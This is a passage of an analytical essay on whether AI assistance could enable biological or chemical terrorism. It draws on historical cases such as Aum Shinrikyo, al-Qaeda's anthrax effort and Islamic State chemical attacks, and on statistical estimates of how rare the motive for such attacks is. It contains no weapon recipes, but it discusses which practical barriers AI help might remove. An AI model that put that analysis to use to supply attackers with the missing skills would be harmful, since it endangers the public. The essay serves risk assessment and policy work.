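Bleek blames Aum's failure as much on the group's bungling as on the inherent difficulty of the task, and he warns that a later group might be less inept. Organisation is part of capability, and Aum was very badly organised for research. Its leader, Asahara, believed in earthquake machines, and his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. An AI system could have answered their technical questions, but it could not have made Asahara listen to bad news. It might have helped more with the conflict between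 keeping the plot secret and finding expertise, since a small group could have sought expert advice without letting in another person.

Aum's persistence also gave it chances that most attackers wouldn't have. Bleek finds that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult, and that the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it. Accidents didn't stop its work either. Under Righetti's assumption about how quickly people give up, fewer than 2% of those who would spend a month on a weapon would spend five years on it. Aum was still trying to kill people with unconventional weapons five years after its first attempt, partly because Asahara could order others to start again, which a lone actor can't do.

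Bleek and Danzig both take this persistence as a warning that failed attacks may come before successful ones. Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one "turns out to be loaded". The chemical programme supports the warning better than the biological one. After several years of trial and error, the cult produced usable sarin, but it never produced a biological weapon that harmed anyone. Persistence therefore seems to have helped where the cult had enough skill to learn from its mistakes.

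### Did the cult simply switch to what worked?

In Bleek's account, the chemical work ran alongside the biological work and eventually replaced it. Asahara concluded from the failure of the biological attacks that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time on them. Bleek doubts that the US government planned such a trick, but the story shows that Asahara noticed one weapon was not working and drew a conclusion about the alternatives.

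Aum seems to have substituted one weapon for another. Biological weapons were difficult to make, so the cult used sarin, which can't spread from person to person. That difficulty may have saved a great many lives in Tokyo without reducing the number of attacks. If biological weapons had been easier to make than sarin, the same reasoning would have led the cult to choose them instead.

Aum's chemical and biological programs overlapped, however. The cult was already building a chemical plant in 1990, before most of its biological failures, and it returned to biology in 1992 and 1993. A planner choosing the most reliable weapon would also have considered guns and bombs. Aum owned assault rifles and was equipped to make more. Yet its most ambitious attack, which used sarin on crowded trains, killed 13 or 14 people, far fewer than Mateen killed with guns in Orlando.

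Aum's leaders seem to have wanted exotic weapons partly for their own sake. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who began studying the cult in 1995, told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that it combined apocalyptic belief with "a fascination for and the capability to acquire ultimate weapons". If that is right, Aum would switch from germs to nerve gas but not to rifles, which did not suit its apocalyptic aims. Most violent groups start with guns and explosives, so Aum's switch from one unconventional weapon to another is only weak evidence about whether they would take up disease if it became easy.

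### Are such groups too rare to matter?

After the Tokyo attack, many people expected others like it. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with CBRN weapons within five or ten years. Righetti cites a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of some kind of CBRN attack in the next five years at 50%. Terrorists later used chemical weapons, but Bergen finds that these have killed few people in the quarter century since September 11.

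These poor forecasts suggest that the experts overestimated how often a group would both want such weapons and be able to use them. Aum's biological programme remains the most extensive known outside a government. Thousands of terrorist groups and cults have existed, and probably few of them wanted what Asahara wanted. Righetti assumes that a similar motive is also very rare among individuals, with well under one person in a million starting work on an epidemic weapon in a given year.

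But a group like Aum is rare for several reasons. It needed a leader with an unusual aim, followers who would obey him, scientific recruits, a fortune, and police who left it alone for years. If any of these had been missing, there would have been no sarin attack. So we can't infer how rare the motive is from how rare such groups are. Ten other leaders could have had Asahara's ambitions but no chemists, and their groups would not appear in any list of attacks.

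Aum's history shows how easily such an attempt could escape notice. The authorities didn't detect its first biological attacks, which took place in and around one of the largest cities in the world. They learned of these attacks only because the cult later succeeded with sarin and police arrested its leaders. If the chemical programme had also failed, Aum might now be known as an eccentric religious group accused of murder. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how far it falls below the true number.

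The Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that Aum is not the only terrorist group with apocalyptic beliefs, which is a reason not to treat it as unique. But such beliefs are much more common than work on a mass-casualty weapon. Aum began as a peaceful group and held a version of these beliefs for about five years before it started that work. An outside observer listing dangerous cults in 1988 would probably have left it out. Even if few groups have the motive at any given moment, it can appear quickly in a group that already has the means.

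The motive was also concentrated in very few people. Most of the cult's members had no part in the attacks, and those who did were following Asahara. This suggests how the cult became an exception to Amodei's rule that ability and motive seldom go together. Asahara supplied the motive and recruited people who had the ability. Few would-be killers have the charisma to do that, but they would not need it if an AI system could do the recruits' work.

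### How writers on AI use the case

Accounts differ even on how skilled the cult was. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Aum as attacking the centre of Tokyo "with limited expertise", and argues that similar groups with AI help could do far more damage, because AI could replace knowledge and resources that were once scarce. Bergen, by contrast, stresses how talented the recruits were. Both are partly right, because Aum's members had plenty of scientific education but little practical experience of the biological work they attempted. An AI system that only raised a beginner to the level of a science graduate would add little to a group like this, which already had graduates. It would have to supply some of the practical skill they lacked.

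*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) makes a narrower claim. It mentions a hypothesis that the cult's chief biologist misunderstood a basic point about the agent he was working on, and suggests that a chatbot could have corrected such a mistake. It also says that the programme failed for other reasons. If Bleek is right that there were several obstacles, correcting such a mistake would probably not have been enough. The example shows that AI could have given useful help, but not that the help would have produced a weapon.

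Amodei uses the Tokyo attack to argue that attackers' lack of skill has protected people from epidemics. He says that Aum and other capable attackers did not use contagious agents because they could not make or obtain them. For Aum this is hard to confirm. By Bleek's account, the cult made serious efforts with only two biological agents, and neither normally spreads from person to person. Its failure with those two suggests that it would also have failed with a contagious one, but doesn't show whether Asahara wanted one. Aum is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of biological weapons in general than about the motive for starting an epidemic.

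Bergen attributes the small death tolls so far to high barriers, but he thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. In 2011, well before capable chatbots existed, Danzig expressed a similar concern about synthetic biology and smaller chemical equipment.

Sceptics focus on the people who would have to use the technology. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, she objects that forecasts in which technologies progress smoothly and linearly ignore "the challenges and the contingencies of the people using them". Aum illustrates her point, since much of its trouble came from secrecy, flattery, impatience and fear of the police. But these were partly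 the faults of one badly run cult. A small, patient group with an honest division of labour would have fewer of them, and we can't infer from Aum's history how far such a group would get.

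## What do other attempts to use biological or chemical weapons show?

Aum's leader wanted to end the world, which makes the cult a poor guide to attackers with more ordinary ambitions. Others have pursued the same kinds of weapons with smaller aims, better training, or an army and territory behind them. We can compare them by what they wanted, what resources they had, what happened, and whether they ran out of motive or capability first.

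### The Rajneeshees and a local election

The Rajneeshees, an Indian guru's followers who had built a commune in rural Oregon, carried out the 1984 food poisoning that accounts for most of the recorded injuries from biological attacks. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek (2022), in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, write that the group only wanted to keep people from voting in a local election. The commune had several thousand residents, plenty of money and its own medical staff. The poisoning came some weeks before the vote, apparently as a rehearsal, and the group did not repeat it on election day. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among food workers, and investigators did not establish that the poisoning was deliberate until the following year.

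Motive limited the harm the Rajneeshees did. They wanted voters to stay at home for a day, so they had no use for a deadlier disease and had reason to keep the outbreak from being recognised as an attack. They could make hundreds of people ill, and there is little sign that they would have killed hundreds if someone had shown them how.

### The anthrax letters

The person who mailed the anthrax letters in 2001 had far more skill. The FBI held Bruce Ivins solely responsible. He worked for the US government and had access to highly secure laboratories, as Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel. The letters included phrases such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great", which helped persuade President Bush's advisers that foreign terrorists now had weapons of mass destruction.

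Doubts remain about the FBI's finding. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no jury heard the case. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that it could not, by itself, establish where the anthrax came from. The rest of the case was circumstantial, and some of Ivins's colleagues never accepted it.

If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, he was one of the few people in the world who could have attempted something much worse. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, note that he had the expertise and access to produce a sophisticated agent but did not use it on a catastrophic scale. Investigators suggested that he hoped to revive interest in a vaccine he had worked on. If the FBI had the wrong man, the motive is unknown, but the letters still suggest a limited aim. Some told the recipient to take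 penicillin, which someone seeking the highest possible death toll would be unlikely to do. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek think the letters were meant at least partly to exploit people's fear of disease and their uncertainty about whether they had been exposed.

Insiders like this seem to be very rare. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a report on START's records of CBRN incidents, finds that violent groups and individuals generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated work with biological agents is "extremely uncommon", and the people who do it are criminals with inside access.

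### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to kill large numbers of Americans, and by 1998 Osama bin Laden was calling the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. But the group's interest in biological weapons seems to have come partly from its enemies' warnings. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, that they had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, Pita and Gunaratna (2009) suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who in 1997 had held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. George Tenet,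 a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum's attack in Tokyo, though both explanations could be true.

The memo is rare direct evidence of how a group came to want a weapon. Al-Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons because he had heard they were easy to make, so in this case a belief about capability helped produce the motive. His own programme soon showed that the belief was too optimistic.

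That programme, code-named "Yogurt", started in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. By comparison, the 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda $400,000 to $500,000. A Pakistani microbiologist ran the work at first, but he achieved little, complained about a lack of money, and lost al-Zawahiri's confidence in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked in Kandahar until the American invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory in late 2001. He then tried to restart the project in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. Pita and Gunaratna regard these failed attempts to recruit scientists as characteristic of the whole effort.

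Such a small budget suggests either that biological weapons were a low priority or that al-Zawahiri believed the talk of easy production. Al-Qaeda could find more money for unconventional weapons. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Harmouch says tests found the material genuine, but Bergen thinks the group very likely bought radioactive waste.

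Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had the ambition, the intent and even the technical capability, and that only relentless pressure from the United States and its allies prevented an attack. Intelligence services broke up laboratories, killed or captured technical staff, and disrupted plots, including one in 2004 for a chemical attack in Jordan that was nearly carried out. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who said al-Qaeda had not attacked the American homeland after September 11 mainly because of the US government's work.

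Morell was assessing his own agency, but the invasion of Afghanistan certainly cut the biological programme short, and nobody can know what Sufaat would have achieved with five more years. A US government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence analysts first thought. Still, it lacked the capability to produce a usable weapon before the invasion, despite running for more than two years, much of that time in a country whose rulers protected it. Harmouch's argument is stronger for the years after 2001, when the group had to hide.

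It is also unclear how much al-Qaeda wanted to use such weapons rather than just own them. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as a deterrent" and might use them if America did so first. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* says neither programme was advanced enough to make the threat credible. In 2023 Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, similarly argued that possession was essential but use would depend on what the enemy did. Other al-Qaeda texts published since 2022 are more aggressive, and one calls for using nuclear weapons on American soil. Harmouch reads them as a sign of renewed intent. They may be, but publishing them took much less commitment than working on a weapon for a month, which is Righetti's threshold for motive.

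### Chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria

From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs meant to spread lethal amounts of chlorine. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people, not the chlorine. American forces killed or captured many of the bombers. The group had the motive and plenty of practice with explosives, but adding chlorine to its bombs did little except cause more fear.

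Its successor, the Islamic State, had far greater resources than Aum or al-Qaeda. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi troops and Syrian Kurdish forces, and between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas, though at lower concentrations than armies had used in the First World War. Very few non-state groups had used a true chemical warfare agent before, and Aum was the first, as Bale and Ackerman point out. Bergen nevertheless concludes that the Islamic State never created an effective programme.

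That judgement is fair if the standard is mass killing. But the Islamic State used much of its gas on the battlefield, to frighten and dislodge soldiers, and a weak agent may have been good enough for that. Binder finds that at least 122 of 284 recorded CBRN attacks took place during an active insurgency, and complains that researchers have confused insurgent use with terrorism for decades. Insurgents have shown very little interest in biological weapons, and that interest never went beyond exploration. Binder attributes this to their limited technical resources, and says they may also have seen less value in such weapons. The Islamic State was under heavy bombardment for most of its existence, which would have discouraged any slow project.

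*Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparative study of the al-Qaeda and Islamic State programmes, proposes that a group uses such weapons only when its leaders want them, it has access to the materials, and it has the technical ability. The Islamic State's leaders clearly wanted chemical weapons, but the group did not have enough technical ability.

### Ricin

Most biological plots of recent years have involved ricin, a plant poison that doesn't multiply or pass from one person to another. Bergen describes three jihadist ricin cases. Kamel Bourgass, an Algerian with links to al-Qaeda, tried to make ricin in Britain in 2003, and an Islamic State supporter tried to do the same in Cologne in 2018. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor they linked to the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. None of the three used ricin on anyone.

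The Gujarat case is still before the courts. In August 2026 a judge refused the doctor bail, according to *અમદાવાદ*, a report by Chavda (2026) in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar. The court reasoned that a medical professional must have known how serious ricin is. It also cited a laboratory in the doctor's home and the illegal pistol and cartridges he had carried on a journey. If the accusation is true, he is an exception to the rule that people with the motive lack scientific training. The pistol also means that the man accused of making an exotic poison already had a working conventional weapon.

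Because the police stepped in, these cases can't show whether the plotters would have failed anyway. They do suggest that many people who choose a biological weapon pick the one reputed to be the simplest, which is also one of the least suited to killing a crowd. Many of them aren't trying to kill a crowd. Of five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012, Binder classes four as plainly criminal rather than political. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek report that about 17% of recorded bioterrorism incidents involve people with private grudges or delusions, and that such people are most likely to attack individuals.

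### When a plot is abandoned

Some plotters give up on these weapons but still plan an attack. Binder lists 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and a conventional plot followed in 12 of those cases. A British couple planned to use ricin in 2016, then turned to a bomb. In 2017, a Sydney cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a chemical plan and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell went back to chemicals, and the police caught its members.

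This is the clearest evidence of substitution in the record. These people changed weapons but still wanted to kill, so a chatbot that made the first plan more workable might have kept them on it. The true number is probably higher than 12, since a bomber who once looked into poison has no reason to mention it. Binder raises the possibility in a footnote that a government might do better not to push plotters away from an unconventional plan that will probably fail, if they would switch to a bomb that works.

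### What counts as success

START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database covers incidents from 1990 onwards. Righetti, using a 2024 version, counts 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Of the 130 attempts to obtain a biological weapon, 26 (20%) succeeded. Individuals acting alone succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts to obtain a biological weapon.

Righetti takes "succeeded" to mean that the attackers obtained a weapon. But the figures are very close to Binder's count of attacks in a slightly later version of the data, which has 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks, 28 of them biological. Binder's success rate is the share of events that reached an attack or an attempt at one. Under either definition, an event can count as a success without harming anyone. Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone by chemical,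 biological or radiological means, and the known deaths over 35 years total 546.

START's researchers explained in War on the Rocks that they record a plot even when a group has only discussed seeking a weapon. This lowers the success rate, because some of the recorded failures were never attempted. Missing other failures raises the rate, since a failed attempt at home leaves less trace than an attack. The 20% figure is therefore not the chance that a serious attempt at a biological weapon will work, and certainly not the chance that it will cause mass casualties.

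Comparisons within the database are somewhat safer. By Binder's percentages, about half of the events involving chemicals reached an attack, compared with about a fifth of those involving biological agents. Differences between ideologies are harder to interpret. All 22 anti-abortion events were attacks, compared with only two of the 22 extreme-right events. Opponents of abortion were probably not that much more skilled. They may have had modest aims, or their abandoned plans may never have become public.

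The number of recorded events has tended to fall since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 has used a toxin rather than a living organism. The public version of the database was last updated in December 2024, according to the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, so it leaves out the Gujarat arrest.

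It also leaves out most ordinary crime. In a companion database of individual perpetrators, Binder found 12 people who had each carried out plots that killed five or more. Together they killed 203 people, and the average of 17 each is more than Aum killed in the Tokyo subway. All 12 had criminal rather than political motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, so the lack of a degree has not been the main barrier, at least to killing on this scale.

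### Which groups look for these weapons?

Case studies overrepresent famous groups, so some researchers have compared groups that sought CBRN weapons with groups that didn't. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer found in *Connections Can Be Toxic* (2012) that an organisation was more likely to pursue CBRN weapons if it had alliances with other groups and was based in an authoritarian country with relatively strong connections to the global economy and the wider world. Contrary to earlier qualitative studies, they found no significant link with religious ideology.

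The alliance finding fits al-Qaeda well, which found Sufaat through a partner organisation in Southeast Asia. But the finding doesn't settle whether motive or capability matters more, because allies can supply the idea of using these weapons as well as the experts and materials. A well-connected host country can also contribute to both, since equipment is easier to buy there and foreign news is easier to follow.

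*Breaking taboos*, a follow-up study of 140 insurgent organisations between 1998 and 2012, focused more on how the groups behaved. Those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. This points towards motive, because attacking a shrine doesn't require any knowledge of chemistry. A group that has already broken one widely shared taboo may find it easier to break another.

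The evidence on religion is mixed. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek cite a later study in which religious groups, especially Islamist ones, were significantly more likely to pursue biological weapons. Both results can be right, because most cases in any study of CBRN weapons as a whole are chemical. Maryland Today reported that Guarrieri and Meisel's comparison of individual violent extremists found no evidence that education affected whether a person would pursue chemical or biological weapons. All these studies include few groups or people who sought such weapons, and they count both a half-hearted enquiry about poison and a laboratory in Kandahar as pursuit.

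### Skill without ambition, ambition without skill

| Case | Aim | Resources | Outcome | What gave out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Keep voters at home | Wealthy commune | About 750 ill, no deaths | Motive |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Fear, perhaps support for a vaccine | An expert's skill, if the FBI was right | Five deaths | Motive, probably |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | Mass killing, deterrence | Safe haven, few scientists, tiny budget | No attack | Capability, then the invasion |
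| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | Deadlier bombs | Experienced bombers | Deaths from blast, not chlorine | Capability |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Battlefield advantage, fear | Territory, taxes, 30,000 fighters | Dozens of crude chemical attacks | Capability |
| Jihadist ricin plots, 2003–25 | Poisoning, scale often unclear | One person or a few | No use of ricin | Capability or police |

The attackers who could handle a biological agent competently had limited aims, and those who wanted mass deaths could not make their weapons work. This is roughly what we would expect if, as Amodei argues, motive and ability are negatively correlated. The table has only six cases, chosen because they are well known, but they don't fit the view that a lack of motive is always what stops attackers. In four of the six, people had enough motive to begin and in most cases to keep going.

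None of the six tried to start an epidemic. Anthrax, ricin, chlorine and mustard gas don't normally spread from person to person, and the Rajneeshees' food poisoning was never likely to spread far. Ackerman and Jacome knew of no non-state group that had carried out a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent. Most groups would not want to infect their own supporters, and Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek expect the COVID-19 pandemic to have reinforced that reluctance. They think the pandemic may have had the opposite effect on apocalyptic cults and others who want to transform the whole world. Al-Qaeda's propagandists noted with interest that an "invisible enemy" had left major economies in ruins.

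Capability could explain the same pattern, since al-Qaeda could not master anthrax and so could not have attempted something harder. The Rajneeshees are the only group in the table whose aim clearly ruled out an epidemic. At least one small group wanted an epidemic. In the early 1970s RISE, a group of young environmentalists in Chicago, planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the earth with people who shared their views. The plan collapsed in 1972 after frightened recruits went to the police.

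## How rare is the motive, and do those who have it lack the skill?

The police learned about RISE from its recruits. If those recruits had just stopped turning up, the plan might have ended without anyone else hearing of it. Other plans may have ended that way, so counting known cases won't show how many people want to start an epidemic. Researchers have to estimate the number indirectly. They also disagree about whether most people who want mass death are unable to cause it. This matters because AI could help people who have the motive but not the ability more than it could help anyone else.

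### Why attack counts don't measure motive

To appear in a count of attacks, a person has to want to attack, believe it is possible, start, keep going, avoid the police and get far enough for someone to notice. A low count could mean that few people want to attack, or that most who want to never get that far. People who think a weapon is out of reach never start, though some would if the task looked easier. Al-Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons after hearing that they were simple to make.

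Plots that do start often go unrecorded. Righetti points out that American state and local police don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped. They may also prefer to keep some cases quiet. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. But some of the experts Righetti spoke to felt strongly that the number of people intending to use ricin was above ten a year, more than 30 times the public figure. Outsiders can't check this estimate. It may include people who never started work on a weapon, though the experts may also know of cases that the public doesn't.

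No trained biologist is known to have started an epidemic on purpose, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 20,000 people could have done so at any time in the past 20 years, and that everyone would have noticed an attack. That makes 400,000 person-years without one. When something hasn't happened in n trials, statisticians often use 3/n as the highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Here that rate is 7.5 attacks per million people a year, or 25 times the rate at which Righetti thinks biology PhDs begin such work.

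Experts disagree about how many people are capable. Two of them gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, ranging from under a hundred to tens of thousands. If the lower figure is right, the record is almost no evidence of what trained people want, because hardly any of them could have misused a viral genome even if they had wanted to.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that haven't happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. They expect this to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a detailed scenario gives underwriters a reason to assign a low probability to an implausible event.

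Pessimism about the threat has been common in this field. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks as a "myth", and criticizes officials for calling the threat imminent without much analysis of who the attackers might be. After the anthrax letters, President Bush said that terrorists "possess these weapons and are willing to use them". Hidden attempts are a reason to be unsure how common the motive is, but they aren't evidence that it is common.

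### Four ways to estimate the rate

Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the wish to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare, though several considered attempts plausible as "once-in-a-generation" events. He used four methods to estimate the radicalization rate.

He began with past CBRN cases. Of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon in START's database, 13 involved something other than a toxin. About half of the people whose education is known had a degree, which suggests that graduates made six or seven of those 13 attempts. Dividing that by some 21 million science graduates over 30 years gives one attempt per 100 million graduates a year. The researcher Rose Hadshar instead asked which organisations that sought CBRN weapons would have tried to start an epidemic if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible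 ones, including RISE and al-Qaeda. Giving the possible cases less weight brings the total to about 2.5 since 1970, or one per 450 million graduates a year. Both figures depend on guesses about what people would have done with abilities they didn't have.

The second method compares epidemic terrorism with other rare violence. Between 1976 and 2018, the United States had one mass shooting a year for every 12 million adults, or one for every 66 million if only shootings in public places count. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial killing or murder-suicide by airline pilots. He considers plots to assassinate the president the closest match, because they also require planning and a very specific aim.

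That comparison seems to contain an arithmetic error. There have been 32 known plots since the Second World War, in a population that averaged 175 million adults over nearly 80 years. That is about one plot per 400 million person-years, the figure in Righetti's appendix, or roughly 0.0025 per million person-years. His main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million.

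Righetti's third method was to estimate how many people hold beliefs that could motivate such an attack. In a 2018 paper, *Who Would Destroy the World?*, the philosopher Émile Torres identified several outlooks that might lead someone to want humanity gone. Righetti estimated that about 450,000 American adults, or 0.2%, hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs whose extreme version could justify an epidemic. He compared the size of online forums and the volume of internet searches with those for mainstream movements, so the total must include many people who are joking.

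He then estimated how many believers accept violence and how many of those act. For example, he estimated that about 450,000 right-wing Americans consider political murder justified, and compared this with about 20 far-right attacks and plots a year, or one for every 22,000 of these people. From this and similar comparisons, he estimated that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 people who accept violence act on it each year. Finally, he assumed that 10% to 50% of those who act would choose to cause an epidemic. The median result is one attempt by an American adult every ten years, with a range of one every seven months to one every 180 years.

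Righetti treats this as a lower bound, because it leaves out killers without an ideology. He mentions Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024 and had no clear political motive. Crooks may have wanted to commit mass violence and "happened to pick a political rally", as a New York Times account put it.

The last method was a survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Their answers implied that one in 100,000 biology PhDs and one in 10 million non-experts would work on an epidemic weapon in 2026. Two respondents gave answers equivalent to one in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he treats the survey's estimates as an upper bound.

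### The resulting rates

The table shows the rates Righetti chose after weighing all four methods.

| Group | People with enough money to try | Starts per million people a year | Range | Starts a year in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | 0.05 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | 2 |

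The last column is the group's size multiplied by its rate, on the assumption that people who couldn't succeed are as likely to start as those who could.

The top of each range is about 100 times the bottom, so the true rate for biology PhDs could plausibly be anywhere from one in 33 million to one in 330,000. Righetti doesn't expect further research to narrow these ranges much.

Together, the central rates imply that two or three people a year start work on an epidemic weapon. Over the three decades START's database covers, that would be about 80 people, compared with 13 recorded attempts by individuals that involved something other than a toxin. Few of those 13 were probably meant to cause an epidemic. Either the great majority of attempts stay hidden, as the ricin experts believe, or the rates are too high.

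Righetti's appendix gives a much lower estimate of one person in a billion a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. That estimate, 0.001 per million, is 10 to 30 times below the table's rates for people without a biology PhD. It averages the figures from past incidents with those from beliefs and makes no allowance for unseen cases beyond what those figures already include. The table's rates are easier to defend if you think police and intelligence agencies know of many attempts that the public doesn't. Otherwise, the appendix's estimate fits the evidence better, especially once the assassination figure is corrected.

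Even a good estimate would be out of date fairly quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. The rate of serial killers in the United States fell from one per 3 million adults a year in the 1980s to one per 20 million in the early 2010s. Neither change depended on a new weapon. But COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, though it showed how much harm an epidemic can do.

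### How many would keep going?

Righetti counts anyone who puts in a month of work, though he expects a real project to take longer. If half of those still working give up each time the project's length doubles, about a third of those who put in a month would reach three months and a twelfth would reach a year. With two or three people starting each year, roughly one a year would reach three months, and one every four or five years would reach a year.

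The halving is only an assumption, and nobody has measured how quickly people lose interest. One study of lone attackers in the United States suggests that some last much longer. On average, 1,900 days passed between their first preparatory act and their arrest, and 80% went more than a year. Members of terrorist groups averaged 370 days. But Righetti cautions that it is unclear how much the lone attackers did in that time, and someone who buys a manual and then does nothing for four years hasn't kept working toward an attack. The study also covers only people who got far enough to be arrested, so it leaves out those who gave up quickly.

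Persistence makes it harder to separate motive from skill. Anyone with a doctorate in laboratory biology has spent years on experiments that mostly didn't work. A person without that training may want to kill just as much but be less used to failure. AI could make the work shorter and less discouraging, but the user would still have to work at it every day.

### People who want everyone dead

Most of the reasons terrorists avoid using disease as a weapon, such as the danger to their own supporters, don't apply to someone who wants to kill everybody. Torres collected 15 cases of people who wanted this or something close to it. They include members of apocalyptic groups who hoped to be the sole survivors, a misanthrope who wrote to the American president every week begging him to "push the button", and radical environmentalists who said they would welcome "any new anti-Human viruses".

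Saying such things on the internet is easy, and Righetti considers only about three of the 15 cases close to what he is trying to count. These are Kaczynski; Seiichi Endo, who worked on Aum's biological weapons; and Eric Harris, who wrote about his hatred of humanity and built several bombs before he and another teenager attacked Columbine High School in 1999. From cases like these, Righetti infers that between 0.5 and 3 science graduates would try to start an epidemic in any 20-year period if they could.

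The three men differed in skill. Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor and Endo a doctoral student in biology, but Harris was in high school and would have had no idea how to release a plague if he had wanted to. Famous cases are a poor sample, though, because journalists and scholars write more about a murderous professor than about an equally murderous man who never managed to hurt anyone.

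In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm. He argues that human characters and circumstances vary so much that almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, will have somebody willing to do it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Nearly everyone would have refrained, but a tiny remainder would have been enough to destroy city after city, and governments couldn't have watched everybody.

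The argument relies on the fact that even a very rare motive will occur in some people if the population is large enough. At Righetti's lower rate of one in a billion a year, a world of eight billion people would still have about eight such attempts annually if everyone had the means. Bostrom doesn't estimate the size of the residual, which depends on what the act requires. Many more people would press a button in a moment of despair than would work alone in secret for a year. His thought experiment shows that a rare motive gives no lasting protection against a weapon that is both easy and devastating, but it leaves open how easy a weapon must be before the residual includes anyone who would use it.

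### The case for a gap between motive and skill

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses which AI abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. In it, Karnofsky writes that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that the overlap with those who would want to is "even smaller". An AI system that could replace an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone who had access to the system. Karnofsky makes the same claim in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), where a footnote cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble a certain kind of virus. The footnote supports the claim about expertise but gives no evidence about motive.

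Karnofsky's claim hardly needs evidence, because fewer people normally have two rare traits than have either one. Amodei goes further and suggests that skill and motive are negatively correlated. He traces the basic worry to a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the "empowerment of extreme individuals".

A hypothetical example shows how much the correlation between motive and skill matters. In a population of a billion, one person in 1,000 has the skill to make some weapon. Among those without the skill, one in a million has the motive. Now suppose a perfect AI teacher gives everyone the skill.

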